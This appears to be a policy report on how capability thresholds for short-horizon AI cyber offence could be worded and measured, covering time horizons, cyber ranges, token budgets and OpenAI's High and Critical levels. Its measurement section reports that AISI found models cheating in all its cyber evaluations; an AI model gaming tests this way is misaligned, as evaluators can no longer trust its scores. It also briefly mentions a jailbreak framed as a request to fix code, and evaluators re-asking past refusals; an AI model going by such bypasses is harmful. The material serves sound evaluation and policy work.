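# Capability thresholds for short-horizon cyber offence in frontier AI models

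## What a threshold for short cyber tasks would have to specify

A capability threshold is a written level of ability that, once an AI model reaches it, obliges somebody to add safeguards, bring in outside reviewers, or hold back further development or release. Most existing thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are AI developers' published policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve such policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the usual procedure. The developer writes down a level of ability that would pose severe risk, tests the model, and compares the results with that level. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set such levels.

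Most frameworks cover cyber offence, meaning the use of software to break into or damage other people's systems. The cyber thresholds written so far mostly describe large feats, such as carrying out a whole attack with no human involved. A threshold for short-horizon tasks would be lower. "Short-horizon" here means work that a skilled person would finish in minutes to a few hours, such as finding one flaw in a given program. This is a working definition, because nobody has yet published a standard for such tasks. Anyone writing one would have to start from texts written for other purposes.

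### Task length in the existing texts

The closest thing to a full survey of cyber thresholds is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It compares the thresholds that six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had in January 2026. None of these thresholds specifies a task length.

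Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, looked for numbers across a wider set of frameworks and found a handful. Magic, a company that builds coding models, wrote of a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of discovering zero-days (flaws unknown to the people who could fix them). It also described an attacker with an undergraduate's skills, three months and $1 million of computing. A 2023 draft from OpenAI would have rated a model high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, for reasons Jackson and colleagues could not establish. None of these numbers specifies the size of the task, so halving the time for a ten-minute job would count the same as halving it for a ten-week job.

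Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, comes closest. It includes a scenario in which AI finds and exploits flaws that "would take human expert teams one month or more" to find. This gives a length in human time, although Meta doesn't specify the size of the team. The scenario also covers only long tasks, so a model that could find only flaws that take experts two hours to find would fall outside it, however many it found.

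California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage in dollars, and the EU's AI Act relies on training compute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum for all developers, but its lowest level is based on a simulated network attack measured in steps (32) rather than hours. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, leaves the definition of dangerous cyber ability blank. The US government's cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so outsiders cannot check it. No published text therefore defines a cyber threshold by task length in hours, with a qualification for Meta.

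Evaluators already measure models by the length of task they can complete, so the gap is not due to the lack of a unit. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that this length had been doubling every few months for cyber tasks.

A threshold stated as a "time horizon" would need to specify which time it measures. Evaluators use the term for the working time a skilled person would need to complete a task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses it for how long an attacker pursues a goal, including preparation, and its cyber data are the days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices. The model's own running time is a third measure. An expert might need two hours for a flaw that takes a model ten minutes, and an intruder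 who uses that flaw might stay in the network for weeks.

### Short tasks and long operations

Finding a flaw in a given program is a bounded task because someone has already chosen the program and decided what counts as an answer. In a long operation, the attacker has to get into a network, move through it and reach a goal. Each stage depends on the earlier ones, and nobody tells the attacker what to do next.

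Evaluators tend to test individual technical skills separately from the ability to plan and carry out an attack. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a catalogue of skills by the testing company Irregular, lists abilities such as finding or exploiting a flaw. It leaves out planning and orchestration because they are not specific to cybersecurity, though Irregular adds that weak planning commonly holds AI systems back. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise uses short challenges to measure the separate technical skills used in an attack, and a different set of 32 environments to test whether a model can attack on its own.

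Anterola and colleagues treat an operation as a chain in which every stage must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If a model completes each of 32 stages 90% of the time, it will complete the whole chain about 3% of the time. At 98% per stage, it will complete the chain just over half the time. These figures are not forecasts, because real stages differ in difficulty and an attacker can often try again. But they do suggest that a model can score very well on short tasks while failing almost every long one, and that a modest further gain on short tasks can then sharply raise its success on long ones.

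Short tasks are much easier to test than long ones. The usual format is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained exercise in which recovering a hidden string proves success, so a computer can grade it. Testing a long operation requires a cyber range, a simulation of a whole network, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that even these may be unrealistic because they lack active defenders. Measurements are also less reliable for long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR's figures for the strongest models were not robust enough for precise comparison, and that METR was still developing longer tasks.

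Cheap tests also make a good first screen. METR's template uses tasks that are prerequisites of a dangerous ability, so a model that cannot do them very likely lacks the ability too. Passing proves much less, since a model may do these tasks and still lack the ability. The screen stops being useful once most new models pass, which evaluators call saturation.

Skill at short tasks matters in its own right because a person or a harness can supply the planning. A person can choose the targets and give the model one bounded task at a time. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. If a model finds a particular flaw half the time, a harness that allows five attempts raises the chance of at least one success to about 97%, provided the attempts are independent and failed attempts have no consequences. A short-task score is hard to interpret unless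 the harness is specified. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computing tasks, depending on the harness.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum sorts thresholds by the quantity they are based on. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model. This is the easiest quantity to measure, and lawmakers have relied on it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts the EU's threshold at 10^25 operations and that of the former US Executive Order 14110 at 10^26. Anthropic (2026) also starts from 10^25 in its proposal for US legislation, together with a test of revenue or research spending.

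More compute does not always mean more danger. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may then make sense. This is already a practical concern for short cyber tasks. Riegler and colleagues put a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, in a purpose-built pipeline that found all nine flaws they had planted in a target. Without the hand-built parts, the same model produced no confirmed crashes and identified the right line of code for two of the nine flaws. Almost all the ability came from the pipeline, which a count of training operations does not include.

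Risk thresholds set an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. They address what people care about, but they are very difficult to apply because someone has to estimate harms that have not happened yet. The harm figures in SB 53 and the RAISE Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) are severity levels of this kind. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) explains why a test score is not enough to estimate such harms. A risk assessment has to identify a hazard, how often it will occur, and its consequences. A model's success on a benchmark task identifies the hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate, but not the consequences.

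A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, and falls between a compute threshold and a risk threshold. In the Forum's judgement, it tracks risk better than compute does and is easier to measure than risk itself, and it is the most common type in cyber frameworks. The difficulty is choosing abilities that correspond to real danger. A short-task threshold would be a capability threshold, and this choice would be especially difficult for it because the tasks that are easiest to grade may not be the ones that limit attackers.

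An outcome threshold is based on how much the model contributes to a particular threat scenario. Meta uses this approach. It ties the threshold directly to real harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to write and harder to test, and a list of them may be incomplete.

The Forum thinks it may work best to filter models by compute first, then compare those that remain with a reference model. It also warns that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. A short-task threshold is therefore probably more useful for triggering closer study early than for making the final decision on release.

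### What the wording must fix

A complete threshold has to settle seven things: the task, its length, the target, the human help allowed, the tools and token budget, the success rate, and the consequence. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes; a token budget caps how many it may use in one attempt.) An invented sentence about bookkeeping contains all seven:

> An outside reviewer must examine a model before release if it finds the planted mistake in a corner shop's tidy yearly accounts in at least half of its attempts. The task takes a trained bookkeeper about two hours. The model has a spreadsheet program and one million tokens per attempt, and gets no hints from a person.

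| Item | Words that fix it | What the sentence means without them |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "finds the planted mistake" | Adding up the columns might be enough |
| Length | "about two hours for a trained bookkeeper" | A slip visible at a glance counts the same as one that took auditors a month |
| Target | "a corner shop's tidy yearly accounts" | The books could be a textbook exercise, or the work of somebody hiding the mistake |
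| Human help | "no hints from a person" | A model passes after a bookkeeper has opened the right page for it |
| Tools and token budget | "a spreadsheet program and one million tokens" | A developer can stop early and report failure, while a customer with more money succeeds |
| Success rate | "in at least half of its attempts" | One lucky find in a hundred may count, or nothing short of perfection |
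| Consequence | "An outside reviewer must examine" | The sentence records a skill and obliges nobody |

A threshold for short cyber tasks would have to specify the skill, the target and the user. Anterola and colleagues assign finding flaws and carrying out end-to-end intrusions to separate levels. They also track exploiting a flaw separately from finding one, because these skills improve at different speeds. The Forum reports little agreement about what counts as security "best practice", so a system that one framework calls "hardened" may be ordinary in another. Jackson and colleagues complain that frameworks often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert.

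The token budget is perhaps the easiest item to overlook. In the network simulation that Anterola and colleagues rely on, success kept rising as the budget grew, without reaching a plateau. They call a threshold without a stated budget "implicitly permissive". They would also fix the number of attempts beforehand, because two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

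Current thresholds often use words such as "significant" and "meaningful" where a finished threshold would use numbers. The Forum accepts that these words leave developers to use their own judgement. A threshold based on uplift, meaning the improvement a model gives an attacker over tools already available, needs an eighth item, the baseline. Jackson and colleagues object to comparing each new model with earlier AI models, because the danger can then grow a little with every release without ever showing up as a large increase.

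They also object to yes-or-no cut-offs and would prefer probabilities. Anterola and colleagues defend a yes-or-no line for their lowest level on the grounds that the change from no complete simulated attacks to some is hard to dispute, whereas any particular percentage would need its own defence. That argument does not apply well to short tasks, because models have long been able to complete some of them. On Cybench, a well-known set of capture-the-flag tasks, the top score is around 93%. Whoever drafts a short-task threshold will therefore have to choose a percentage and justify it.

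A good threshold needs more than precise wording. CSIS points out that an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous, and asks evaluators to state the harmful outcome, the actor and what they already have, the bottleneck the model removes, the resulting change in speed, scale or reliability, the human and physical constraints that remain, and whether defenders gain too. A tester can work out what to run from the seven items, but without something like the CSIS list, nobody can tell why the result should trigger anything.

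### Dual use

The last entry on that list is the most awkward for short tasks. Finding a flaw is the same work whether a defender wants to patch it or an attacker wants to use it, which security people call dual use. The bookkeeping model is also dual use, because both the shopkeeper and a dishonest clerk would like to know where the mistake is.

This was the issue in a June 2026 dispute. The US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that consisted essentially of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which programmers do every day. Anthropic answered that the flaws looked relatively simple and that other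 public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards.

AI systems help defenders, but they find more flaws than they fix. In a competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS. That left seven flaws known but unpatched, and such flaws are more useful to attackers than to anyone else.

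A threshold set on short flaw-finding tasks would cover the defenders' best tools as well as the attackers'. Fewer defenders need a model that can carry out a whole operation, crossing a network unaided to reach a goal, although firms that test their clients' security do. METR's template tries to address this overlap by comparing a model's potential for catastrophe with its potential to improve security. If the potential for catastrophe is disproportionate, the template suggests limiting deployment to verified users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that current thresholds set duties for developers but do little to settle who downstream may have the capability. This omission matters for short tasks because a flaw-finding test measures skill, not intent. The consequence clause therefore has to separate defenders from attackers, through rules on who gets access and how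 quickly patches are released.

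## How short tasks and whole attacks are measured

For short cyber tasks, evaluators report either the share of separate exercises that a model solves or its time horizon. For whole attacks, they count the steps the model completes in a cyber range. Most of the public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the testing company Irregular. A threshold stated as a percentage or a number of hours will probably be based on tests like these and share their flaws.

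### From task times to a time horizon

METR devised the time-horizon method for software engineering, and other groups have since applied it to hacking. It has four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, and the evaluator records how long each task takes them.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, usually several times each.
3. The evaluator fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve, which in this case falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. Task length goes on a logarithmic scale, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten minutes to twenty.
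4. The evaluator finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the 50% time horizon, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines it.

One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths (the numbers are invented):

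| Human time | Successes in 20 attempts | Fitted curve (h = 1 hour, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 10 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 6% |

The curve fits closely, so the model's 50% horizon is one hour. When b is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, four times the even odds at one hour, so the task must be a quarter as long. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. For 99%, the formula gives about 36 seconds.

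The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b), where h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes with a b of 2, but under four minutes with a b of 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

The right percentage depends on how much a failure would hurt the attacker. Someone who can retry as often as they like loses little by using a tool that works half the time, but if one failed attempt would expose them, they need a much more reliable tool.

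### Cyber time horizons so far

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, tested models from several years on five benchmarks, with tasks that take a human expert from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every five months. Peters later listed the study's limits. Each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions.

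The grant that Peters describes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* led to Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit that repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the results in the newsletter *Import AI 452* (2026). Ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the human times for 291 tasks. The two strongest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

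AISI uses its own private suite of separate exercises and prefers to measure horizons at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI says this estimate applies when the model has 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resemble those in the suite. A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, puts the horizon of the leading models at about two hours under the same token limit.

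| Study | Tasks | Source of the human times | Latest horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Five benchmarks, up to 25 hours | Estimates made with AI help; fastest teams in competitions | 6 minutes at 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, 2026, as Clark reports it | 291 tasks | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 3.1 to 3.2 hours at 50% | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 months since 2024 |
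| AISI, 2026 | 70 to 96 tasks, depending on the publication, up to 12 hours | Timed experts for over a third; expert estimates for the rest | About 2 hours at 80% with 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

Most of the difference between the two studies' horizons in the table must come from how each study measured them, so the figures do not form a single trend. Going from six minutes to a little over three hours takes about five doublings, and the models are only about eight months apart. That would mean a doubling every seven weeks, about three times as fast as either study's own trend. At Peters's rate, six minutes would have grown to only about 18 minutes in that time.

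The human times are a likely reason that Peters's cyber horizons fell so far below METR's figures for software. Some of these times came from the first team to solve a challenge in a competition, so they are the fastest anyone managed. If a typical expert needs an hour and the fastest team needed ten minutes, the study records an hour-long task as a ten-minute one, and every model's horizon comes out too short. Peters agreed, in reply to a reader, that this could explain a large part of the gap.

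*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) also took its human times from a competition. In March 2025, 8,129 human teams registered for the event, and two AI teams entered four agents. The paper measured the agents' horizon against the top 1% of the human teams. A competition yields far more human timings than any evaluator could pay for, but the reference is then an elite team working against the clock, while a threshold would probably refer to one skilled professional.

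AISI's own times are better, though their quality varies. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, which could be too high or too low. The longest tasks were timed least often because timing an expert for a full working day is expensive.

The doubling times agree better than the horizons do. If every human time is too short by the same factor, all the horizons come out too short as well, but this does not change the growth rate. AISI estimates that the doubling time for cyber tasks is 4.7 months, and leaving out one model at a time moved the figure only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. For software, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites METR's estimate of 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval from 107 to 161 days. So cyber skill has probably been growing about as fast as programming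 skill, as one would expect if much of hacking is reading and writing code.

These rates are not stable either. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months three months later. The next two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the faster trend, and AISI would not say whether they marked a new one. A threshold based on a forecast, such as "models will reach four hours by next spring", would have been wrong twice within half a year.

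### Models have outrun the longest tasks

AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

This method stops working when a model succeeds at almost every task, because the evaluator needs tasks on which the model sometimes fails to find a 50% or 80% point. If a model succeeds at everything up to 12 hours, a curve that turns down at 20 hours fits the results about as well as one that turns down at 200, so the upper error bars for both models are very large. AISI says that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate horizons at all. It keeps the limit partly for this reason.

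Some published horizons are therefore extrapolations. *More compute, more capability* reports an 80% horizon of about 14 hours for the leading models with 50 million tokens, which is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May. AISI gets a finite answer from a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves, so the result must depend partly on the penalty. The Lyptus study also has a horizon longer than its longest tasks, which took people about 6.8 hours according to an unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers allowed ten million tokens instead of two million. The unsigned summary says they reran only the tasks the model had failed, so part of the gain may come from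 a second try rather than the extra tokens.

It is safe to say that the best models have time horizons of more than eight hours on tasks of this kind, but the 14-hour figure is rough. The difference hardly matters for a short-horizon threshold. If "short-horizon" means minutes to a few hours, the leading models of spring 2026 were already past nearly all of that range, at least on exercises like AISI's.

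### Graded tasks

AISI also sorts its separate tasks by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels. A "technical non-expert" has a technical background but little knowledge of security. An apprentice has roughly one to three years' experience in security, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert more than ten. The version of the suite that AISI uses for historical comparisons has 18 tasks at the technical non-expert level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and 8 at expert.

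The experience a task requires and the time it takes are separate measures. A task might take an expert 40 minutes, yet an apprentice might be unable to do it in a month. Under a threshold defined only by hours, that task would count as easier than three hours of routine work, so a drafter may want to specify both time and experience.

Models have moved up the levels quickly. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every leading model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

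At the end of April 2026, AISI published a comparison of four models on its expert tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. Headlines about GPT-5.5 "overtaking" Mythos Preview rest on the gap between the first two scores. All four scores are whole multiples of 1/105, which is what 21 tasks with five attempts each would produce. If AISI used that design, GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos Preview out of 105 attempts. Mythos Preview had also scored over four points higher a few weeks before. The gap of nearly 20 points between the top two models and the other two is much harder to attribute to chance.

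Irregular's private tests show the same rise on a different set of exercises. Each "atomic" task tests one skill, and experts write new tasks so that no solutions are in circulation. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the leading models' average score on the hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular warns that the points on its chart come from different models with different harnesses. Some of the rise is therefore due to better tools around the models.

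### A simulated attack on a company network

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that AISI built to test models on a whole attack. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The model starts with a foothold in the network but no passwords. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

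Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's May post gives 3 of 10. By May, AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

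With only ten attempts, a model that finishes 3 times could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and one that finishes 6 times could have a rate anywhere from 26% to 88% (95% intervals). The completions alone therefore cannot establish that the newer checkpoint is better on this range. The Cooling Tower results do suggest that it is better, because the earlier checkpoint could not finish Cooling Tower at all.

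The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of full completions, because every attempt contributes to it. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt. A model that finished 30% of the time would then pass each step about 96% of the time and complete about 18 steps on average. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22, so its failures came later in the attack than this calculation predicts. Real attempts seem to stall at particular hard steps. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI notes that a model may stall like this because it lacks the skill for that step or because it can't keep a long plan together.

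Which explanation is right matters for a threshold, because a test of separate tasks should detect a single missing skill, but only a cyber range will detect a problem with planning. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a set of long scenarios, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail to sequence them or to recover from their own mistakes.

The latest results from Irregular cover both kinds of test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

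| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real, current software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Two of the three kinds of short task left hardly any room for improvement, while success on the long scenarios more than doubled. This fits the view of a long attack as a chain of stages. A threshold based only on those two kinds of task would have shown a modest change between the two models, even though the second was much better at completing long scenarios. Evasion, the third kind of short task, still had room for improvement.

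The test on real systems is perhaps the most informative of the five, because nobody has planted a flaw for the model to find. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days in widely used software. Experts predicted the difficulty of Irregular's challenges, but below the top category, "elite", their ratings did not match the models' results. The older model solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any elite challenge. A threshold based on "hard tasks" would therefore need to specify for whom the tasks are hard.

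### Token budgets

The results above depend heavily on the token budget. AISI says that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones range with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 100 million, some models finished, and the newer Mythos checkpoint did so more often than not. A regulator who ran the same test with a limit of 10 million tokens would have placed all of these models below the threshold.

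Progress between those two points is gradual. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rises log-linearly with computing effort, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount of progress. Going from 10 to 100 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 1 to 10 million, but takes ten times as many extra tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, so even AISI's highest scores are probably lower bounds.

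Larger token budgets also improve results on separate tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

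A fixed token budget distorts results most on long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a person needs, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that the two rise together. Roughly, a minute's work for a person takes a model thousands of tokens, and an hour's work takes millions. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which shortens the measured horizon even if the model is just as skilled. The problem is milder for short-horizon tasks, which is one advantage of basing a threshold on them. A budget of 50 million tokens should be generous for most tasks of an hour or two.

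The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. AISI found that the trend among models from the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If that held generally, a doubling time of 4.7 months at the low budget would be closer to three months at the high one.

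These attempts would cost an attacker little. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt on a separate task, and always less than $60. An attempt on the range with 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The difficulty for evaluators is the number of attempts, since a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each, all repeated for every new model.

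In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to publish a curve of success against tokens instead of a single score. The curve shows what attackers could do with the tokens they can afford, whether they are poor or wealthy. Irregular prefers to measure cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at very small token budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. Evaluators can justify stopping at the budget where cost per success is lowest.

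A curve is awkward to use as a threshold because a legal text needs a single limit. A drafter could choose one point on the curve, such as a success rate at a stated number of tokens. But token prices fall, so a number of tokens that only a government could afford this year may cost very little in three years. A limit in dollars would adjust automatically, but different evaluators would have to agree on prices. METR (2026), in a note on how to measure ability, offers a simpler test of whether the measure needs to include spending. The raw score is enough if it barely changes with spending, but not if it keeps rising.

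### What the scores miss

The most obvious problem is saturation. On the public test Cybench, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and it has risen further since. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were close to saturated. The two models scored similarly on them, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Newer, harder benchmarks later showed the gap.

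Saturation does less harm to a threshold than to a ranking. A regulator can still use a saturated test to see which small or open-weight models have reached the level that large ones passed a year earlier. By AISI's measurements, the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months on cyber skills. But a threshold that nearly every new model crosses triggers the same duty for all of them and doesn't help the regulator decide which deserves closer study.

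Another weakness of public tests is that their solutions are on the internet, which models train on, so a model may pass by remembering an answer. Evaluators call this contamination, and Irregular reports that some older models' Cybench scores had to be lowered because of it. It is hard to say how much contamination inflates current models' scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post, reports that the model scored 100% on an exploit benchmark and 39% on one rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt test may be harder, so contamination need not explain the whole drop. The rise in scores on Irregular's private tasks is better evidence that much of the progress is real, since those solutions were never public.

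When a test is private, outsiders cannot check whether its tasks are any good, and a developer cannot find out in advance whether a model will pass. Anyone relying on a threshold based on that test has to trust the tester.

A model can also pass by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When a model submits the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task, this proves that it got the string, but someone has to read the record of the attempt to find out how. This weakens the case for grading short tasks automatically.

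The absence of defenders matters most for the ranges. AISI's networks have no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but declines to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Irregular's tests suggest a similar limit for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which had no success against fully hardened targets. So a full completion of The Last Ones is good evidence about the many organisations with poor security, but weak evidence about a bank. This limit is less serious for a drafter than it may seem, because many hospitals and town councils are poorly defended. It is still a reason not to treat the range as a stand-in for "hardened" targets, and it bears on the proposal by Anterola and colleagues to base a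 common minimum on this range.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that a test of offence alone also leaves out any help the same models give defenders. RAND had earlier given people the harder capture-the-flag tasks, with the chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours to work in. Both novices and technical users found them very difficult. With newer AI agents, people without any cyber expertise can solve them all. Novices can now do far more, but the net danger also depends on how much faster defenders find and fix the same flaws, which a capture-the-flag score doesn't measure.

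Finally, evaluators put more effort into elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, for some models than for others. The harness alone can change a score a lot, as in the comparison that Riegler and colleagues cite. AISI uses a simple harness for its time horizons to keep results comparable over the years, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. One of these models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, and AISI got round the refusals by asking again. Counting each refusal as a failure would have made the model look less capable.

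The 2025 competition with two AI teams was meant to solve this by inviting outsiders to compete at elicitation. The best of the four agents finished in the top 10% of all registered teams, or the top 21% of those that solved anything. Attackers will tune their tools at least as hard as the entrants did, and for longer. A developer testing its own model has some reason to tune less, because a low score lets it avoid the safeguards. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* deliberately used simple methods so that its scores would be a lower bound on what a competent user could get from each model. A threshold could likewise include a minimum standard of effort that specifies the harness, the budget and the number of attempts in writing. A low score from a test below that standard would not count as a pass for the developer.

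## OpenAI's High and Critical cyber levels

OpenAI has two written cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and applied both to real models in 2026. Its published decisions give some idea of how loosely worded thresholds work in practice.

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines the High and Critical levels. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, but only where they could cause "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, which is far above the thresholds in SB 53. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger.

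OpenAI must not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be sufficient, it must "halt further development". The company may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them, but it must announce this and remain more protective than the competitor.

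To classify a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a given level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders and can ask experts for a deeper study. The group bases its recommendation on "holistic judgment" as well as the scores. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

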